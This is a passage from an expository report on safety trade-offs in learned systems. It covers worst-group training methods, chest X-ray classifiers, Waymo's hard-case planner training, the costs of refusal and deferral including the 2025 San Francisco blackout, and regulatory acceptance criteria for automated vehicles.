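| MultiNLI | 82.8 | 66.4 | 81.2 | 64.8 | 81.4 | 77.7 |

Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points and raised worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 points. But the worst group may be tiny, so total errors can still rise. In 100,000 photographs with the same mix as the CelebA training set, about 850 would show blond men. Group DRO would make at least 350 fewer errors on them and about 2,350 more on everyone else. It would reduce total harm only if an error on a blond man were nearly seven times as bad as any other error. Nobody would claim that about hair colour, but a missed pedestrian could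 easily be seven times as bad as an unnecessary stop.

Oversampling failed on MultiNLI, where it lowered both figures. Sagawa and colleagues think it overemphasised the rare group at the expense of the others.

Group DRO also did little at first. With standard settings, the networks fitted almost every training example, including those in the rare groups. All the group losses were close to zero, so it hardly mattered how the program weighted them. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy with either method was at least 99.9% in training but 41.1% on new images, so training accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. Group DRO clearly helped only on Waterbirds, where it raised worst-group accuracy on new images from 60.0% to 76.9%. The large gains came when the researchers kept the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, either by stopping training early or by strongly penalizing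 large parameters. With the penalty, worst-group accuracy on new CelebA images was 86.7% under group DRO but only 37.8% under ordinary training.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, tested 20 training methods on 12 data sets, training more than 10,000 models. They found that the benefit depends on why a group does badly. In one experiment they weighted all groups equally, or all classes where they had no group labels, but only while training the part of the network that turns features into an answer. This raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points where the data contained misleading clues and by 11.9 points where one class was much rarer than another. It brought no gain where some attributes were simply under-represented, and accuracy fell by 0.4 points where the test contained attributes absent from the training data. None of these methods can make up for the gaps in coverage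 described in the previous section, because a missing scenario has no examples to reweight.

Developers can also improve worst-group accuracy considerably by changing how they choose among versions of a model they have already trained. On six data sets, Yang and colleagues found that the version with the highest overall accuracy had a worst-group accuracy that was, on average, 15.0 points below the best available. Choosing by worst-class accuracy instead, which requires no group labels, reduced the shortfall to 1.8 points.

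### Chest X-rays

Yang and colleagues also trained models to predict whether a chest X-ray shows any disease, using two hospital collections, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. They defined groups by the patient's demographics and the correct answer. The table gives accuracy in per cent for models trained with group labels. The milder form of reweighting uses the square root of the usual weights.

| Training method | MIMIC-CXR: average | MIMIC-CXR: worst group | CheXpert: average | CheXpert: worst group |
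|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.2 | 68.9 | 86.9 | 50.2 |
| Mild reweighting | 78.2 | 70.3 | 82.1 | 70.0 |
| Full reweighting | 78.2 | 71.6 | 78.7 | 75.7 |
| Oversampling | 78.1 | 71.9 | 79.0 | 75.3 |
| Group DRO | 76.9 | 74.4 | 78.9 | 74.5 |

On MIMIC-CXR, reweighting helped the worst group without measurably lowering the average. On CheXpert, mild reweighting lowered average accuracy by 4.8 points and raised worst-group accuracy by 19.8. Full reweighting lowered the average by another 3.4 points and raised the worst group by another 5.7. The loss in average accuracy for each point gained in the worst group more than doubled, as in the following-distance example. The results on the two datasets probably differ so much because CheXpert is far less balanced. Its smallest group makes up 0.3% of the training data, compared with 2.6% in MIMIC-CXR.

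Part of the drop in average accuracy on CheXpert may come from where the model draws the line between healthy and diseased, and have little to do with what it learned. AUROC measures how well a model ranks X-rays from healthy to diseased, regardless of where that line is. Under group DRO, AUROC on CheXpert rose from 84.8% to 86.0%, although average accuracy fell by eight points. The model became slightly better at telling the X-rays apart and seems to have moved the line, which a developer can also do after training. Moving the line has a drawback. Worst-case precision fell from 37.6% to 28.3%, so a larger share of the model's answers of one kind were wrong. On MIMIC-CXR, group DRO did make the model worse at ranking X-rays, lowering AUROC from 85.2% to 83.7%.

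This helps explain why Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) found less benefit from worst-group methods in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*. They used the same two collections, grouped patients by ethnicity, sex or age, and selected models by AUROC in the worst group. By that measure, no method did significantly better than balancing, in which each group appears equally often in training. One form of hard-example mining, which gives more weight to examples an earlier model got wrong, did worse than balancing.

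Wrong labels may be part of the reason. A program assigned the labels based on radiologists' reports. A radiologist checked 1,200 reports that the program had labeled as showing no disease and agreed with the label on only 64.1% of them. Agreement was lowest for the oldest patients, the group on which the models also did worst. Giving those patients more weight in training would also have given more weight to wrong labels.

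### Equality by making some groups worse off

Zhang and colleagues also tested methods that aim for equal error rates instead of better performance on the worst-performing group. These methods add a penalty to the loss when the model finds disease more reliably, or raises more false alarms, in one group than in another. As the researchers increased the penalty, the gaps between groups disappeared, but for every group AUROC fell and the predicted probabilities matched actual rates less well. Any increase in the share of cases found came with a matching rise in false alarms.

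The "levelling down" objection in philosophy is that equality can be achieved by making some people worse off and nobody better off. If a scan reader misses 10% of cancers in one group and 20% in another, a hospital can make the rates equal by missing 20% in both. Similarly, a car that detects pedestrians less well at night than by day could be made equally good at both by worsening its daytime detection.

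One reply is to drop equality as the aim and maximise the performance of the worst group, as group DRO does. Making performance worse for the better-off group then achieves nothing. Zhang and colleagues add that a developer can always make such a model equal by degrading it for the other groups, but the reverse is much harder. However, this rule permits any loss in a better-off group that doesn't make it the worst group. In the scan example, it ranks miss rates of 19% and 19% above 10% and 20%. If the two groups are equally large, that means many more missed cancers overall.

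Zhang and colleagues therefore also recommend Pareto optimality, which means that no group could do better without another doing worse. This isn't enough to choose between rates of 19% in both groups and rates of 10% in one and 20% in the other, since either could be Pareto optimal. Someone still has to decide how much a missed cancer in one group counts relative to one in the other. Some gaps may also exist because one group's cases are harder, for instance because older patients often have several illnesses at once. Zhang and colleagues advise finding out why a gap exists before trying to close it.

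### Training a driving planner on hard cases

The best evidence here that focusing on difficult cases can improve average performance comes from Waymo. In *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula*, Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) trained a planner, the component that decides how the car should move, to imitate recorded driving. They had more than 14,000 hours of recordings, cut into over five million ten-second segments. In about half of a random sample of segments, no other road user was moving.

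The researchers identified the hard segments using simulations that Waymo had already run to test other planners. They trained a separate model on these simulations to predict whether a planner would cause a collision or near miss in a given segment. They then sorted the training data into ten equal parts by predicted difficulty and trained planners on different selections of the data. They tested these planners in simulation on 20,000 randomly chosen segments, so each kind of situation counted in proportion to how often it occurred. Route progress compares the distance the planner covered with the distance the recorded driver covered.

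| Training data | Collision (% of segments) | Any failure (% of segments) | Route progress (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All segments | 1.46 | 3.33 | 81.2 |
| Random tenth | 1.50 | 3.28 | 81.1 |
| Easiest tenth | 4.15 | 5.91 | 81.9 |
| Hardest tenth | 1.23 | 3.10 | 78.0 |
| Mostly hard throughout | 1.17 | 3.07 | 80.7 |
| Even mix, then increasingly hard | 1.25 | 2.92 | 80.5 |

Training on any of the three selections that favoured hard segments led to fewer collisions than training on the full data set, although each used a tenth as much data. In the "mostly hard" selection, about 57% of the samples came from the hardest tenth and 2% from the easiest. The gradual selection began with equal shares and ended with about 36% from the hardest tenth and less than 1% from the easiest.

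There was still a trade-off, but it didn't show in the overall average. On the easier segments, the planners trained on the hardest tenth or mostly on hard segments did no better, and sometimes did worse, than one trained on a random tenth. They were especially likely to leave the road or their planned route. Bronstein and colleagues conclude that the easy segments had become too rare in training. The planner trained only on the hardest tenth also covered less distance. The gradual version avoided most of these losses but had more collisions on the hardest segments than the other two.

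Some of the differences are small compared with the variation between training runs. The reduction in collisions from 1.46% to 1.25% is about twice its standard error. In their summary, the researchers also claim a 14% improvement in keeping to the route, but that difference is only about 1.3 times its standard error. They call the rates comparable when they discuss the results.

A collision in 1.25% of ten-second segments is about one every 13 minutes of simulated driving. A planner that crashes this often still has a lot to learn, and training on hard cases is least likely to hurt average performance at that stage. The result may not hold for a planner already close to the limit of what its data and sensors allow. The difficulty score also did not account for severity, so a scraped mirror and a struck pedestrian could count as equally hard.

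### Do larger models and data sets shrink the trade-off?

More data of the same kind made little difference at Waymo, where the planner trained on every segment did no better than the one trained on a random tenth. More varied data seems to help more. Yang and colleagues compared image models first trained on different general-purpose image collections, and worst-group accuracy rose consistently as the collections became larger and more diverse. Changing the type of network had mixed effects.

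But higher worst-group accuracy does not mean a smaller trade-off with average accuracy. Broader pretraining could raise both, yet further reweighting could still lower the average by as much as before. Reweighting would lower the average less if pretraining taught the network to recognise whatever separates the rare cases from the common ones, such as ice in the following-distance example.

A larger network can represent more separate rules, which should reduce conflicts caused by limited capacity. But the networks in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments were large enough to fit nearly every training photograph of a blond man, and they still misclassified more than half of the new ones. Liu and Feng see promise in large models that combine images and language because these might reason about situations missing from the driving data, but they caution that such models also generate false information.

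The National Academies expect better results from mixing several models, or switching between them as conditions change, than from putting everything into one model. A car could use one model on dry roads and another on ice, so that training for one surface would not worsen performance on the other. The car would then have to detect ice in time to switch, and the detector would also have to learn from rare examples.

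Bronstein and colleagues varied the selection of training data but kept the planner's design the same. To test whether scale reduces the trade-off in driving, a company could also vary the planner's size, train each size with several shares of hard segments in the data, and measure performance on easy and hard segments separately. The trade-off would be shrinking with scale if larger planners lost less on easy segments for the same gain on hard ones.

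## When is it better to exclude a scenario than to train for it?

A developer whose model fails on flooded roads can keep it off them instead of training it to handle them. The developer can narrow the operational design domain in advance, so that the system never sets out in the excluded conditions. Or the developer can let the system run but have it decline each case that looks unfamiliar or in which its confidence is low. Either approach makes sense only if refusing does less harm than the failures it prevents.

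Some exclusions are much easier to carry out than others. A car needs only a map to stay off freeways, which California ordered Waymo's cars to do in November 2026, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Floods are harder to exclude because a map can't show exactly where and when they will happen. After one of its robotaxis drove into a flooded lane in San Antonio, Waymo restricted service during intense rain and in areas prone to flash floods, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026). A rule like this works even if the car can't recognise water, but it also stops service on many roads that stay dry.

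### What a refusal can cost

In the invented example from the first section, keeping model A off flooded roads halves its harm to 19,890 units. Model B handles the rare scenarios better but still drives through floods, and it causes 978 units more harm than the restricted model A. Excluding floods from A is therefore better than switching to B only if each of the 1,000 refusals causes less than about one unit of harm, the amount caused by a single failure on an ordinary road.

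B's developers can exclude scenarios too. Declining reduces harm whenever a refusal costs less than the expected harm of an attempt, which is the failure rate times the severity:

| Scenario | A: expected harm per attempt | B: expected harm per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary road | 0.01 | 0.012 |
| Work zone | 1 | 0.4 |
| Flooded road | 20 | 5 |

If a refusal causes 10 units of harm, A should decline floods and B should drive through them. If it causes half a unit, both should decline floods, and A should also decline work zones. Including refusals, A then causes 15,390 units of harm and B causes 16,368. When each model declines wherever that reduces total harm, A does less harm if a refusal causes less than about 0.6 units, and B does less harm above that. In this example, training for rare cases reduces total harm only when refusals are fairly harmful.

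The harm from a refusal depends on what happens next. A rider whom a robotaxi turns away in a storm may stay at home or cross the same flood with a human driver. If human drivers failed on 2% of flooded roads, each refusal that led to such a trip would cause 2 units of harm, twice the limit for A. When a screening system declines an image, the patient has no result until a clinician looks at it, and a disease may go untreated if no clinician does. The harm also depends on when the system refuses. A car that never leaves the depot inconveniences one person, but a car that stops halfway through a junction blocks everyone behind it, possibly including an ambulance.

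An excluded scenario can also stay excluded, because a fleet that never enters floods collects no data on them to train the next version. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) explain in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* how their employer, Waymo, tries to expand its operating domain deliberately. For each release, managers decide which new conditions to include, such as denser fog, and leave out any they aren't confident the car can handle.

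### Answer rate and error rate

Research on selective prediction, in which a model may decline to answer, uses two measures for case-by-case refusals. The answer rate is the share of cases in which the system acts. Researchers call it "coverage", but it has nothing to do with scenario coverage. Selective risk is the error rate among the cases the system answers. In the set-up of *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a method for decision models built on language models, the model gives each input a risk score *r* and answers only if *r* is no higher than a threshold *τ*:

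answer rate = share of all cases with *r* ≤ *τ*

selective risk = share of wrong answers among the cases with *r* ≤ *τ*

Each threshold gives one pair of numbers, so researchers can trace a curve by moving the threshold across its whole range. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) does this for scientific reasoning.

Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 scans wrong when it answers them all, an error rate of 10%, and we let it decline scans, starting with those it gives the highest risk scores. If the scores are worthless, refusals remove right and wrong answers in equal proportion, and the error rate stays at 10% however many scans the model declines. If the scores are perfect, the first 100 refusals remove all 100 errors, and the error rate reaches zero while the model still answers 90% of the scans. Real models usually fall somewhere between. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective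 Classifier?* (2025) measures the gap between a model's curve of error rate against answer rate and the ideal curve. Only some models come close to the ideal, and one cause of the gap is a change in conditions between training and use.

A system may have to refuse many inputs to reach a low error rate. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) cites a 2017 experiment in which Geifman and El-Yaniv reached an error rate of 2% on ImageNet photographs by letting the network answer only 60% of the time. They used a lenient standard that counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's five best guesses. Refusing two inputs in five is workable for software that labels a photo library, but not for a car that has to get through junctions.

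El-Yaniv and Wiener showed in 2010 that, in theory, a selective system can avoid errors altogether and still answer nearly everything as its data grow, according to *Knowing When to Quit* (2026). But their result holds only for a finite set of candidate rules and for data without noise, in which the input always determines the right answer. The input doesn't determine the right answer when, for example, black ice looks just like wet asphalt.

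Selective risk also doesn't account for severity. Barring A from floods halves the harm, but it only lowers the answer rate to 99.9% and the failure rate on the remaining encounters from 1.06% to 1.04%, changes that few people would notice. Chow's 1970 analysis, which *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) treats as the classical starting point, assigned an explicit penalty to refusals. If the severity of errors also varies, the car should decline when its chance of failure exceeds the refusal penalty divided by the severity of a failure. With a refusal penalty of one unit, the car should decline above a 1% chance of failure on a flooded road and above 5% in a work zone, but never on an ordinary road, so no single confidence threshold fits all three.

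An overall answer rate can also hide which people the system refuses. If people over 85 make up 5% of the patients in a screening programme, and the system declines all of them but answers for everyone else, its answer rate is still 95% and its error rate may well fall.

### Recognising what to decline

The calculations for A assume that the car recognises every flooded road. Each missed flood causes 20 units of harm on average, so if the car misses more than about 5% of them, A causes more harm than B even if refusals cause none. False alarms can also make A worse than B. If the car recognises every flood but also declines 1% of the other 999,000 encounters, it makes nearly 10,000 needless refusals and only 1,000 justified ones. At half a unit of harm per refusal, A's total rises to about 25,200 units, well above B's.

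Developers usually have to train the component that recognises an excluded scenario, and they may have very few examples of it. A common shortcut is to use the model's own confidence. Many classifiers end with a softmax, a formula that turns raw scores into probabilities that add up to one. According to *Explicit Abstention Knobs*, Hendrycks and Gimpel made the highest of these probabilities the standard baseline in 2017 for spotting both wrong answers and unfamiliar inputs. But the formula divides probability only among the labels the classifier has. If those labels are car, bicycle and pedestrian, and a horse appears, the three probabilities still add up to one, and one of them can still be 99%.

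It is hard to predict from test results how well such detectors will work on the road. To measure a detection rate, testers have to pick some inputs that the model was not trained on, and the rate depends on which ones they pick. A detector that reliably flags snow may be useless for smoke. Testers also cannot include conditions that nobody has thought of, so detection rates have the same limitation as the coverage metrics in the second section.

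Recognising a scenario isn't enough by itself. IBTimes UK reports that in the case that led to Waymo's flood recall, the software recognised the water and slowed the car but still let it drive into it.

### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal methods set a threshold with a statistical guarantee. They work with any model that produces a score, and they need a calibration set of labelled cases that the developers kept out of training. Suppose A's flood detector gives every road a score, and the calibration set contains 999 flooded roads. The developers set the threshold at the tenth-lowest of these roads' scores, so the detector misses nine of them. When the next flooded road is ranked with these by score, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places. The detector misses it only if it takes one of the lowest ten, so the chance of a miss is at most 1%.

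This argument doesn't depend on how the detector works or how its scores are distributed. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) describes a general version, conformal risk control, in which developers use the calibration set to choose a setting *λ* such that:

expected loss at *λ* ≤ *α*

Here *α* is the highest average loss they will accept. The loss can be any measure of error that has an upper limit and moves in only one direction as *λ* increases.

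The guarantee holds only on average across floods, so a detector could meet it and still miss every flood at night if those make up less than 1% of the total. It also doesn't limit false alarms, so a poor detector can meet the 1% target by flagging nearly every wet road. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification* similarly warns that models that predict a range of values can produce ranges too wide to inform a decision.

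The method also requires examples of the scenario that the developers want to exclude. To claim a miss rate of 1%, they need 99 floods in the calibration data, even if the detector misses none of them. If one encounter in a thousand is a flood, collecting that many takes about 99,000 encounters in ordinary driving.

The calculation assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration cases and the new case could have come in any order with equal probability. A new camera can break this assumption, as can a new city with muddier floodwater. The assumption also fails if most of the calibration floods came from one storm, because the next flood will come from a different one. The true miss rate could then be 2% or 60%, and the calculation would give no warning. Developers can recalibrate once they have labelled cases from the new conditions. *SHIFT-JEV* aims to keep selective risk below a target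 as conditions change, but it relies on labelled data that arrive only after each new set of conditions. With floods, cars would already have encountered the new conditions by then.

### Handing the case to a person

A system that declines a case can pass it to a human, which researchers call deferral. This reduces harm if the human's expected harm plus the harm caused by waiting is lower than the system's own expected harm. But humans also make mistakes. Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026) reports that, in one case from the US National Transportation Safety Board, a remote worker told a Waymo robotaxi to drive past a school bus that had its lights flashing. Sometimes a remote worker can't solve the problem. The same outlet reports that in August 2025, remote assistance failed to get a robotaxi through traffic near a fire on a California freeway, and the highway patrol drove the robotaxi to a car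 park about 30 minutes after the call.

Remote workers can also handle only a limited number of requests. Suppose there are 70 of them and each request takes a minute. If 60 requests arrive per minute, hardly any car waits long. If 80 arrive, the backlog grows by ten cars a minute, and after half an hour 300 cars are waiting, the last of them for more than four minutes. The harm from one refusal therefore depends on how many other cars are refusing at the same time. The calculations for A and B don't include this effect.

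Waymo treats unnecessary stopping as a risk in its own right. Favarò and colleagues list twelve criteria that the company applies before a release. One of them, "impeded progress", covers improper slowing, temporary stops, and strandings that end with someone retrieving the car. Waymo predicts the rates of these events, such as their duration relative to the amount of driving, and compares them with targets. It considers events near high-speed routes, delays to other vehicles, trips that the car can't finish, and collisions that stopping may cause. The targets depend partly on deployment size. Favarò and colleagues don't publish them, so outsiders can't tell how much delay Waymo accepts for each collision avoided.

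### The San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage produced so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

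Waymo's data for the state regulator show 1,593 stoppages in the affected area, according to The Voice of San Francisco. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) describes them as lasting two minutes or more. KQED and SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, both report more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but a Waymo spokesperson told The Voice that just over 800 cars entered the area, so some must have stopped more than once. The 1,593 stoppages amount to about one for every four or five dark signals crossed.

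At least three of the cars obstructed emergency services. SFCTA reports that they delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, which can kill a patient, and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. People had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times. The city's emergency staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a Waymo representative at a regulator's conference in January spoke of a "small number of instances" in which cars had obstructed first responders.

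Robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the remote workers treat each car separately.

Accounts of the cause differ. Waymo blames the surge in requests. KQED reports that the company employs 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles, while CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* says about 70 are on duty at any time. CBS News also reports that mobile phone service failed and the cars lost contact with Waymo. If so, extra staff could not have helped those cars. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a connection and blamed regulators for requiring one. By contrast, Missy Cummings,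 a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to regulate remote operations and make sure they have a backup for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

Waymo responded by making its cars request confirmation less often. It had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when it first deployed the cars, and they had worked in smaller outages. It then began giving the cars information about power cuts so that they would cross dark junctions more decisively. This makes sense if the checks caused more harm through congestion than they prevented, which seems likely in a large outage. But the evidence on safety is incomplete. KQED reports Waymo's statement that the 7,000 crossings passed without incident, but remote workers had presumably approved some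 of them, so the figure doesn't show how safely the cars would cross alone.

The company could also have excluded the whole area sooner. Waymo managers told city supervisors that the cars had coped well early in the blackout, and that they had not cancelled trips in progress because they wanted riders to reach their destinations. Waymo suspended the service only in the evening, after it was clear that the electricity company's repair estimates had been too optimistic. An earlier pause would have left many people without a ride but kept cars out of the junctions. California has since given emergency crews the power to impose such exclusions by directing robotaxis to avoid an emergency area, according to The Voice of San Francisco. From July 2026, the state law also requires companies to connect first responders to a person within 30 seconds.

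On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco, and some ran out of power and had to be towed (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). Nobody reported injuries. Better handling of dark traffic lights would not have prevented this jam. The mayor then asked the state to set standards for robotaxis during major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026).

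An average rate of stops can easily miss events like these. In 2026, Waymo gave a figure of half a million trips a week. At that rate, the 1,593 stoppages during the blackout amount to about one for every 16,000 trips in a year. The published criterion on impeded progress sets no explicit limit on how many cars may stop in the same area at once.

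## How much harm is tolerable, and compared with what?

An acceptance criterion is the condition a system must meet before people accept its remaining risk. For a driverless taxi, it might be "no more than 10 deaths per 100 million hours of driving". A validation target is the amount and kind of evidence accepted as showing that the system meets the criterion, such as a set number of hours on the road without a certain mistake. A dangerous taxi can reach its validation target by luck, while a safe one may not have driven enough to reach it yet.

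Betschinske and colleagues describe how developers who follow ISO 21448 decide how much harm is acceptable and how to test for it. The developers take one hazardous behaviour at a time, such as braking hard for no reason, and choose a benchmark for it, perhaps the national rate of injuries in rear-end collisions. They use the benchmark to derive an acceptance criterion for the harm the behaviour could cause. They then choose test methods and validation targets for the scenarios the car is likely to meet in its lifetime.

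ISO 26262, the older standard for faults, offers little help in deciding how much risk is acceptable. *Risk Management Core* (Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues, 2024) explains that engineers who use it rate each hazardous event by its severity, how often the car is in the relevant situation, and how well the driver or others could control the event. The ratings determine which safety measures they must take, but the standard gives no figure for how much risk those measures remove or how much may remain. This worked for driver assistance because the driver could overrule the system. The driver's own ability therefore served as a stand-in for acceptable risk, but a driverless car has no driver to provide one. Salem and colleagues don't propose a criterion, because they think choosing one requires negotiation across society.

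### Six kinds of criterion

Suppose a fleet of driverless taxis drives 100 million hours a year in a city of five million people and kills 18 of them. In the same number of hours on the same roads, average human drivers would kill 40 people, competent and careful drivers 20, and an older automated shuttle 15. These numbers are invented. If *r* is the taxis' death rate per 100 million hours, the main criteria give these results:

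| Criterion | Rule | Limit in the example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed maximum rate | *r* ≤ a set number | 10 | Fails |
| No worse than existing systems | *r* ≤ rate of a comparable system | 15 | Fails |
| Competent and careful driver | *r* ≤ rate of such a driver | 20 | Passes |
| Positive risk balance | *r* < rate of average human driving | 40 | Passes |
| Minimum endogenous mortality | added deaths per person per year ≤ a small fraction of the lowest natural death rate | 5 per million people | Passes (3.6) |
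| As low as reasonably practicable | adopt every safety measure whose cost is reasonable for the harm it prevents | none | Depends on the measures left |

The National Academies cite a baseline of one error in a billion for safety-critical systems, which is a fixed maximum rate. Developers know such a limit in advance and can apply it without data on human drivers. But a strict limit can keep out a system that would save lives. The taxis fail the limit of 10, although they would prevent 22 deaths a year if they replaced average drivers.

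Railway engineers often require a new system to be at least as good overall as an existing one, a rule known as *globalement au moins aussi bon*. This comparison is harder for learned systems because developers often use machine learning for tasks that no earlier machine could do. Developers can then compare the system with people instead. Under a positive risk balance, automated vehicles must cause less harm on average than human drivers do. Average human driving includes drunk and distracted driving, so this standard is more lenient than the one regulators in Europe have preferred, which compares the vehicle with a competent and careful driver.

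Minimum endogenous mortality, also used for railways, starts from the rate of death from internal causes, such as disease, in the age group where such deaths are rarest. If that rate is 100 per million people a year and a new technology may add at most a twentieth of it, the limit is 5 per million. The taxis add 3.6. If the fleet doubles, they add 7.2 and exceed the limit, even though they are no more dangerous per hour and the extra taxis could prevent another 22 deaths a year by replacing average drivers. The rule limits the risk a technology adds, without subtracting the risk it removes.

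"As low as reasonably practicable", a principle of British health and safety law, has no fixed limit. Suppose an extra radar would cost 12 million a year across the fleet and prevent three deaths a year, or 4 million per death prevented. The developers must fit it if that is a reasonable price. If radar has become cheaper, a design without it that was acceptable five years ago may no longer be.

According to Betschinske and colleagues, ISO 21448 lists positive risk balance, minimum endogenous mortality, "as low as reasonably practicable" and two versions of the comparison with existing systems as possible bases for a criterion. The taxis could therefore pass or fail depending on which basis their developers chose. The developers would also need different data for different bases. Minimum endogenous mortality requires population statistics, a positive risk balance requires an analysis of how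 much risk the system removes, and "as low as reasonably practicable" requires a study of which further measures are feasible.

### Combining a limit with a duty to improve

Developers who only had to meet a fixed limit of 10 deaths per 100 million hours could stop at 9, even if a cheap change would reduce the rate to 6. If their only duty were to do what is reasonably practicable, they could release a system that is as good as current technology allows but still far too dangerous. For example, a sign recogniser that misses one stop sign in 200 might be the best available, but a car that relied on it would regularly fail to give way.

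A safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, can include two separate claims: that the system meets a numerical target with a stated level of confidence, and that its developers have reduced the remaining risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

Suppose a driverless forklift has to recognise when a worker waves it through. The first claim might be that it wrongly detects a wave in at most one of every *N* cases where nobody has waved, with *N* chosen so that the forklift is at least as safe as one with a human driver. The evidence comes from test data that the developers have not used to build or adjust the model. To support the second claim, that they did all they reasonably could, they need records of the designs and data they tried, how much each one helped, and when further work stopped making much difference. They need both kinds of evidence because the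 forklift could miss the target despite all reasonable effort, or meet it when they could reasonably have done more.

Critics can dispute either claim. The first relies on a test result that may no longer apply if the forklift moves to a warehouse with different lighting, so the operator has to watch for such changes. The second is uncertain because engineers don't know which safety measures work best for learned models, and improvement may have levelled off only because the team ran out of ideas. Meeting the numerical target will sometimes require more spending than is reasonably practicable, and the company then has to consider whether to build the system at all.

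### European and UN rules

European law already makes the competent and careful driver the standard. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), in force with later amendments, covers the automated driving systems of fully automated vehicles. As Salem and colleagues quote it, the manufacturer must define the acceptance criteria and derive validation targets from them. UN Regulation 157 covers cars that drive themselves in some conditions but still have a driver to take over.

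*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) found that both regulations define unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk "increased compared to a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". Neither defines risk or safety itself. The drafters clearly accepted that some risk would remain. For example, Regulation 157 states that an automated system can prevent some, but not all, of the collisions that a competent human driver could not prevent.

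Nolte and colleagues consider this relative idea of safety essential. A car that avoids all risk by driving very cautiously is of little use. If lawmakers assumed that safe means free of risk, their rules could leave manufacturers unsure what is legal or keep the technology off the road.

The UN's vehicle forum adopted a broader regulation on automated driving systems in June 2026, but it is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that it was expected to take effect in about a month. But the United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft, numbered 185, on 30 July and gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, it will take effect around the end of January 2027.

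Regulation 185 uses the competent and careful driver as a general concept rather than a simple test. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the draft relied more on the manufacturer's safety management, a safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). Manufacturers will have to work out much of the comparison themselves. In May 2026, the UK proposed asking each manufacturer, through guidance, to explain how it applies the concept, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). A manufacturer could compare its system with a reference driver (a model of how a competent human would react) or with a list of behaviours.

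### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write a statement of safety principles with two aims. Automated vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads in Great Britain should be safer with these vehicles than without them. A fleet could miss the second aim even if every vehicle in it met the first. In the taxi example, average human driving causes 40 deaths per 100 million hours and the taxis cause 18. If cheap taxis led people to travel so much more that 222 million hours in taxis replaced every 100 million hours of human driving, the taxis would cause about as many deaths as the driving they replaced.

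The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft statement, contains ten principles, including obeying traffic law, adapting to the weather, dealing safely with emergency services and driving autonomously only within the vehicle's design limits. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) says the Act is expected to be fully implemented in the second half of 2027.

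Earlier, the Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, had consulted on three standards: a careful and competent driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and "safer than the average driver". All respondents wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer. In a later government consultation, 56% supported the careful and competent standard and 39% opposed it. Some opponents thought it too low for machines that don't get tired or drunk, while others doubted that vehicles could meet it.

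The standard also leaves open how good a careful and competent driver is. British agencies have adapted the framework that examiners use in driving tests. According to the UK government, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a stricter definition for automated lane keeping, under which the driver must be good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. In workshops that the UK government commissioned, people found the phrase "careful and competent" somewhat ambiguous and accepted it more readily once they understood that it meant better than average.

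Some respondents wanted a numerical target instead, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. The UK government rejected this for now. British trials are too small to show whether a vehicle meets such a target, collision rates vary between types of road, and some police forces have had problems recording collisions. Collision statistics are also available only after collisions happen, so ministers would not have them when deciding whether to authorise a vehicle.

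Ministers would instead judge how vehicles behave. The UK government believes that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the fleet will be as safe as such drivers. This is doubtful for learned systems because their worst failures may be rare. Someone who passes a driving test on dry roads usually knows not to drive into deep water. A learned system could do just as well in the test and still misjudge one flooded road in five, as model A did in the invented example at the start. Behavioural tests can support the government's belief only if they include enough of the scenarios in which machines fail and people don't.

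### When a lower total hides a transfer of risk

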